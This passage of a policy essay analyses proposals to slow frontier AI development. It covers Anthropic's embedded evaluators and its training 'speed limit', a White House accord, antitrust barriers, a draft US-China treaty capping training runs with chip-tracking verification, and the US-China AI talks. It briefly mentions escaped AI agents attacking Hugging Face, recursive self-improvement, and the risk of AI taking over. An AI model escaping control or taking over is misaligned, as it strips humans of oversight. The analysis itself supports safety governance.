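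Embedded evaluators would follow the work as it happens. Amodei wants them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both the training process and the resulting model. A company that had promised to delay a training run could show them what its largest groups of chips were running. A promise not to use a new model for research would be harder to check, because the evaluators would need to know which model wrote each piece of code or ran each experiment. The company's internal records may contain this information, but outsiders cannot see them.

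Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors act for a public authority that can punish the bank. Anthropic chose to let its evaluators in, and under a voluntary arrangement it could ask them to leave, though other labs would notice and learn something from that.

An early case suggests that outside evaluators can be useful. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and gave it access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also publicly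 contradicted Anthropic, saying that the company's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Redaction is a reasonable way to keep rivals from learning how close a race is, since an evaluator can still publish whether a company is keeping its commitments. Everyone else then has to trust the evaluator, and trust that the company did not redact anything merely because it was embarrassing.

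### Who agreed, and what the White House Accord contains

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei within hours, according to *AI*, a post in Parekh's technology newsletter (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. He and Amodei have long disagreed about China and open models, and Nvidia would also lose sales if labs bought fewer chips for training. Parekh describes Washington's first response as calling the plan a hoax.

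Other opponents were mainly concerned about China. Speaker Johnson warned that month about a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had argued more broadly in August against creating any agency to regulate AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licenses. He predicted long waits for approval and said the rules would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

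At the end of September, however, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

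The Accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving it legal force. The reported commitments concern how carefully a company checks its models and don't limit how fast it may improve them, which may be why Nvidia could sign.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second of Amodei's steps because it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back what they sell. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers could complain that the companies had denied them better products, much as they could complain about price fixing. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

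Six days later, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks weak on that evidence alone, since courts generally want proof that competitors actually agreed, and executives are free to express similar opinions. But if the four companies met to settle how long each should wait before its next release, they would create that proof.

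Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share test methods or warn each other about an incident without limiting what anybody sells, but a joint limit on the rate of progress would restrict what they sell. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but it would give much less protection to a company that took part in an agreed slowdown.

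Unlike a waiver, an act of Congress requiring every frontier lab to wait would not depend on the labs reaching an agreement. It would also bind any company that would refuse to join one.

### The speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation on November 30. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

| Part of the law | What it would require |
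|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A wait before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
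| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment if safety and security have not kept up |

The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without human help and understanding, but might be able to in the near future. A mandatory wait would prevent each new model from being used immediately to build the next. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that he proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified regulator could extend.

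Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which may grow longer. During the wait, it may use the new model for safety and security work if it considers the model safe to use internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure. The difference between 14 and 90 days also roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

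A simple calculation shows what such waits could achieve. Suppose the next model would take W days of research with the old model's help, and the new model would make the same research g times as fast. Without a wait, the research takes W/g days. With a wait of w days, the lab works at the old speed for w days and at the new speed after that, so it needs w + (W − w)/g days. The wait therefore adds w(1 − 1/g) days. If W is 180 days, the next model arrives after:

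| Wait | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If a new model only doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows progress by about 7 percent, and even a 90-day wait slows it by only a third. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait slows progress by about 40 percent and the 90-day wait by more than 80 percent. So a speed limit would mainly protect against a sudden acceleration and would not do much to restore the pace of two years ago.

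### Measuring capability and counting days

*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, by Leicht (2026), argues that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. Opponents can therefore attack supporters for things those supporters do not want, while supporters promise benefits that might never appear. The speed limit is one of the more specific proposals, but somebody must still decide which models are "significantly more capable", when the clock starts and what counts as capabilities research.

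One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next an average probability of one in four (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz reports in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI began using it as a yardstick and that Anthropic published relative figures for its own models on December 4. He thinks it could help with pacing if regulators used it as one of several measures.

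Perplexity changes smoothly, so it can reveal small improvements that a test with pass marks would miss. But it mainly reflects the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Much of recent models' ability at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning later in training, which a limit based on perplexity alone would not restrict. Publishing the figures also lets every lab see how close its rivals are, a risk that labs could avoid by giving the figures only to evaluators.

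A company could also get around a rule that applies only to large improvements by making many small ones. A bill introduced in California in early December has a simpler test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that its waiting period would run from the last time the developer changed a model's weights. During that period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research on frontier AI. Any further training would presumably restart the waiting period, so a company that kept adjusting a model could not use it to automate that research.

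The California bill would also cap the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier research. To check such a cap, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies regularly publish how much of their computing power goes to customers, safeguards, capabilities research and other research, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Computing power is easier to measure than a model's abilities, but auditors would still have to decide what each computing job was for. For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

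The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a rule with no waiting period, under which a lab would have to release a model to the public before using it for its own AI research. This would prevent labs from secretly pulling far ahead of what everyone else can use. Mowshowitz understands the aim but fears the incentives the rule would create, most obviously that a lab in a hurry to use its new model would have a reason to release it before it was safe.

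### What a limit would have to slow

A limit would have to cut Anthropic's rate of progress roughly in half to return it to its pace before the acceleration that METR found. In the example above, a 90-day wait cuts the rate by only a third when each new model doubles research speed.

A cap on computing power could do more. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a lab's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. The lab in their example begins with 64 percent of its computing power in that research, so the cap would cut the research to about 23 percent of the computing power it had before. If speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimate implies, the lab would then work at about 48 percent of its former speed. By this rough measure, the cap would only undo the recent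 doubling. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

### Whether the labs slowed down

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and delayed full internal use of one model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that some launches slipped as a result. The company moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

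Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the company may lose less than six weeks of progress.

Other companies have shown no clear sign of a similar change. OpenAI cancelled one model in September, but a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November. On November 18 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Eleven days later Google DeepMind credited Gemini's leap to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow. Hassabis had supported Amodei's first essay within hours of its publication.

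Release dates show no sign that the September promises changed what most companies did, but this evidence is imperfect because labs may have trained the autumn's models before then. The labs had agreed that everyone should slow down but not on who would do what, and antitrust law discouraged them from settling it.

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's announcement. Its shares rose almost 16 percent that day to $106.45, their highest close since the company went public on November 19. Technology stocks were recovering and Anthropic had just joined some major share indexes, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it weakens the argument that they would have punished the company severely for such a short delay.

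### Whether the leading company gains

The leading AI company has an obvious reason to favor a freeze, because a freeze would preserve its lead. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models. Anthropic's regulatory proposals include a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the number of calculations used to train a model). Sacks also objected that this threshold could apply to smaller developers.

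Under a second condition, Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The California bill has a similar test based on research spending. Small companies would therefore be exempt from both, though a fast-growing one might come under the rules just as it began to challenge the leaders.

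Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on which models a new one has to outperform to trigger the wait. If the wait applies only to models better than every existing model, the leader waits and its followers can use the time to catch up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait works this way, since it applies to models that advance the frontier. If the wait applies whenever a company improves on its own last model, every company waits equally and the ranking is more likely to last. Thresholds that block training altogether could favor the leader most, because a company just below the threshold may be unable to cross it even if its rival already has. Amodei's proposals contain both a wait and thresholds, so it is reasonable to suspect that they protect the leader, but lawmakers could write the rules to burden the leader more than its followers.

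### Promises without a penalty

Anthropic describes its November steps as experiments, so it can end them at any time. It also decides for itself whether the safety work is good enough in January, and it faces no consequences if it judges that work too leniently. It has rewritten a stronger pledge before.

Amodei replies with what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy good practices because they want the same employees and customers. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This rewards companies for behaving well, and evaluators would make it harder for a company to be rewarded for a practice that exists only on paper.

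Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is not convinced by Anthropic's case for setting an example. Anthropic says its example works best when it leads, so he argues that it has to race to set one, which pulls other companies into racing too. He also thinks the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still badly inadequate. The record since September supports him so far, because the practices other companies have accepted in the Accord are mostly the ones that do not slow them down.

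A law would add a real penalty, since testers could block a release or a training run. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. He wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Liability is also one of Tan's remedies for races, and it has the same weakness here.

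### China, and the opposite complaint

Sacks is right that an American law would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including tighter export controls, and a large enough advantage to allow reasonable precautions. The figures on computing power above support his answer if the slowdown is modest. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if Chinese labs made full use of every day, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

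Other critics think the plan is much too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China as well. The initial pause resembles the unilateral first steps Osgood proposed, though he would probably have started with something smaller.

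Amodei thinks stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would help greatly, American labs could gain much of that time by using their lead in computing power to slow down together. If Lifland is right that it will take longer, the United States is unlikely to have a big enough lead, and a slowdown would have to include China.

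## A draft treaty to halt the largest training runs, and how it would be checked

One of the most detailed plans for a halt that includes China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues want to stop work toward superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. They accept that neither the United States nor China would sign the treaty today, and wrote it for a time when leaders are more worried.

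### What the draft would ban and allow

The draft treaty would limit training runs by the number of calculations they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's regulatory proposals. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

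The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, partly because nobody can recall those with open weights. Developers could train them further, but only with up to 10²³ calculations. The exception for existing models matters more now than in 2025, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking. A treaty signed today would freeze AI at a much more dangerous level than one signed when the draft appeared.

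The rules on chips would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities, register them within 120 days and give two weeks' notice before moving them. Factories could go on making AI chips only if inspectors could track every one.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, cheaper to train or easier to train on scattered computers, as well as research on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted. For self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, the treaty's technical body could allow training above the main limit.

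### Who would enforce it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Punishment would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb a project that aimed at superintelligence, and the other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence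 depends on it.

The voting rule leaves a large gap because China could veto inspections of Chinese sites and the United States could veto inspections of American ones. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council similarly shielded it under the Biological Weapons Convention. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would also gather their own intelligence and could act on "credible evidence" without the council's consent. But neither would lightly bomb a data center in a country with nuclear weapons, so the realistic penalties between them are sanctions and a return to racing.

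A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though sanctions followed. They mention stronger measures a treaty could include, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips.

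### Finding the chips

When Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on verification, cites his answer as a sign of how contested unilateral restraint is. To address his concern, inspectors would first have to know where the chips are.

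Governments would require owners to declare their clusters, then compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Inspectors might even visit aluminum smelters, which use about as much power as a large data center, to make sure that nobody had converted one. The draft's commentary gives a timetable, which assumes that authorities start with the largest clusters:

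| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time it needs to reach the 10²⁴ limit | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The two right-hand columns match well at the cluster sizes shown but not at sizes in between. A cluster of 900 could finish a banned run in 13 days, while the authorities might take 100 days to find it. However, such a run would only just exceed the limit. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster about three and a half years, so the low limit gives inspectors a margin for error.

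*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a cluster can get before each kind of check fails. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Intelligence agencies could do better, but a secret project with 1,000 chips would need only one in 20,000 of the total. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

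New chips are much easier to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, a secret project would depend on chips that its government had hidden before the treaty began, and those would wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that tracking new chips and watching declared ones would remain feasible even if dangerous training came to need far fewer chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

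### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so they need very fast connections. Answering customers' requests takes much less communication. Inspectors could therefore replace the cables between chips with slower ones, which would let a data center serve customers but make large-scale training very difficult. They could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared results.

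A determined government might hide training inside apparently ordinary work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online analysis, names three safeguards, any one of which would give its author confidence that such checks would slow training substantially:

- proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes;
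- recomputing the outputs so accurately that almost no hidden data could get through.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw, because much of its computation goes into running the model on practice tasks.

Tamper-resistant chips could eventually report on their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that a capable government could not secretly defeat, and they think fitting such controls to existing chips might take another one or two years. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site and switching off any chips that nobody can check.

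AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's labs, with access to the internal messages, code and computing records that the companies already keep. The inspectors could see whether a lab was using AI to automate its research, which satellites and power meters could not detect.

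This replaces a technical problem with a political one. Anthropic, for instance, would have to show inspectors from China the kind of evidence it redacted from METR's report.

The methods therefore differ greatly in how ready they are:

| Task | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centers | Satellites, power data and sales records | |
| Finding small clusters | Sales records and informants, with many gaps | Chips that prove their location |
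| Counting chips at a known site | Inspectors and cameras | |
| Telling training from other use | Inspectors inside labs, slower cables, switching chips off | Automatic checks that protect secrets, tamper-resistant chips |
| Checking research | Interviews, employment records and informants | Reliable screening of what people ask models to do |

A location check would time a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established and invasive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The paper adds that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch active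 deception, is not yet feasible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

### When cheating does not pay

Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of being caught is p. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL, so complying is better when p is greater than G/(G + L). That threshold is 20 percent if G is 10 and L is 40, and 80 percent if G is 40 and L is 10.

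The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Suppose intelligence agencies have a list of 100 suspicious buildings and know that one holds a secret cluster, but can't tell which. Twenty inspections would have a 20 percent chance of finding it. To reach 80 percent with the same number of inspections, the agencies would have to shorten the list to 25.

Detection is useful only if it comes before the cheater has a decisive lead. This table shows the chance of catching a project before it succeeds, if inspectors have the same chance each month:

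| Chance of detection each month | Project takes 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 98% |

If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of discovering a project each month, and deterrence requires a 20 percent chance of discovery before the project ends, they would deter a year-long project but not a three-month one. Recursive self-improvement could shorten a project that much. Governments would also need time to respond. If that takes three months, inspectors have to discover a year-long project within nine months, and their chance of doing so falls from 46 to 37 percent.

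The penalty must also be believable. If a cheater thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of a penalty of 40, L is effectively 10. With G also at 10, the required chance of detection rises from 20 to 50 percent. A threat to bomb the data centers of a nuclear-armed state may therefore deter much less than its severity suggests.

A government's beliefs about superintelligence matter at least as much. Scher and colleagues think the gains from cheating are illusory, because the cheater would die along with everyone else. A government that agrees would see G as negative and need no inspections to deter it. But a government that expects to control its superintelligence may put G so high that hardly any inspection system would deter it.

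### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls threefold every year. If that continued after the treaty began, a model that had required 10²⁴ calculations would soon require far fewer:

| Years after the start | Calculations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
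| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, developers could train this model without seeking permission, because it would need fewer than 10²² calculations. By then, a run just under the ban would be as productive as one about 100 times larger at the start. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven on its own.

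For this reason, the treaty would depend heavily on its restrictions on research. If they cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the model would stay above the 10²² threshold for almost 18 years instead of four.

Research is harder to police than training, since a few people with ordinary computers could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, and offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could examine permitted training runs for new methods and screen the questions people put to AI models. Cheats would want to use monitored computers, which make up most of the world's supply, but these checks could not reveal work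 in a secret data center. Informants might reveal it, but the Soviet germ-weapons program had a huge staff and still hid its scale for 14 years after the treaty banning it came into force.

AI's contribution to research weakens the plan further. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI, so inspectors could concentrate on whether anyone was training new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this assumption no longer holds. Inspectors would now also have to check what people were using existing models for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive and perhaps impossible. A secret project that used AI in place of researchers would also have fewer people who might report it.

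### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China also paused but other countries were unrestrained, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose denying chips and chip-making machines to every country that stayed out of the treaty, and letting members keep using AI under supervision to give countries a reason to join.

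This could work against most countries for as long as so few companies make the equipment. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cooperate, as well as the United States and China. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers a precedent. A country outside the treaty would pose a greater danger if it could manage with older chips or if a member secretly helped it. Military action might stop a weak state, as Israel and the United States tried to do when they attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but it would be far riskier against a nuclear power such as Russia if it refused to join.

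### Inspectors as spies

Inspectors checking that a lab is not training a new model may also learn how it trained the last one. The draft's protections against this include barring inspectors from taking data away and letting military sites rely more on automatic monitoring and less on visits by foreigners. But the rule on clusters above 16 H100s would also apply to armies and intelligence agencies, which would be especially reluctant to let a rival's inspectors in.

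AI Frontiers replies that the labs' secrets are so easy to steal that inspection would not change much. That may be true today, but it is a poor argument to make to a government that is spending heavily to protect those secrets. A better reply is that a secret training method is worth less while the treaty bans its use. But if the treaty collapsed, the secret would regain its value, and the United States, which has more to reveal, would have lost more than China. The draft acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead.

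### Whether arms control suits AI

A more basic objection is that traditional arms control was designed for things such as missiles, which are few, visible and mostly held by governments. AI is software that private companies build and that anyone with the weights can copy. It also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate. If the computing needed for a given model fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time.

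The draft treaty resembles civilian nuclear inspections more than missile limits. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor more than 700 facilities, many of which serve ordinary purposes, by tracking the material needed for a bomb. AI chips are a similar bottleneck because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. AI's many uses and private ownership therefore do not rule out verification.

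But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps shrinking, whereas physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs. The treaty would also have to succeed more completely than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which it is modeled. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty, and the world has survived, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build a superintelligence "even once".

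No existing method could guarantee that for decades. A slowdown of a year or two would be much easier to check, because there would be less time to train a dangerous model on hidden chips, and inspectors could concentrate on the large data centers that produce nearly all the leading models. The case for a short agreement therefore depends more on whether the two governments would let each other's inspectors in than on new verification technology.

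## What the United States and China have agreed, and what might make them agree to more

During 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government promised to slow down. They are a long way from letting each other's inspectors into AI labs.

### What the summits produced

In November 2023 the United States and China recognized a need for formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon.

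Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new government talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September Xi spent three days in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements that followed, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that according to the White House both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese statement still calls it AI.

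Xi wanted more than this. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why an incident channel could matter. If an American company's escaped agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might assume that Washington had sent them, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a warning would also reveal to a rival that a lab has built something capable of escaping, so a government may be tempted to keep quiet. Governments can also share only what their own companies tell them. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would call for a warning, or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,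 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips and rented computing power.

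China's official account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), covers AI only briefly. In it, Xi calls on both countries to communicate more, guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account lists superintelligence among the fields in which Trump wanted more cooperation. The governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their phrase for the relationship as a whole, but the account does not indicate whether the plan will cover AI.

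BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made a stronger claim about Shenzhen. It reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not describe them. China's account does not use the phrase, so the report is weak evidence that the leaders settled anything specific.

The other claim comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he then spoke more narrowly of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would violate the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. China's account mentions neither version.

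| Commitment | Who announced it | What the other side or outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | Whether officials meet |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Whether it works, but not whether each side reports every incident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | Almost nothing |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A news report | Nothing until someone defines them |

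None of these is a treaty, and neither government has announced a penalty for breaking any of them. Even if both were sincere about keeping humans in charge of military AI, neither could confirm that the other was doing so. The commitment is also open to interpretation, since an officer who glances at a machine's list of targets and approves all of them is arguably involved in the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is just as hard to verify, but it covers a single decision and its meaning is less open to dispute.

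Some analysts value the contact itself. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the case for meeting even though the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new working groups and crisis channels as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two militaries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

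These steps resemble the small opening moves that Osgood recommended, except that the two governments took them together. Neither government gave up much, so the steps are weak evidence that either would accept a limit requiring a larger sacrifice. The Geneva talks also began as a modest exchange of views and did not lead to any limit on development.

### How China describes its own position

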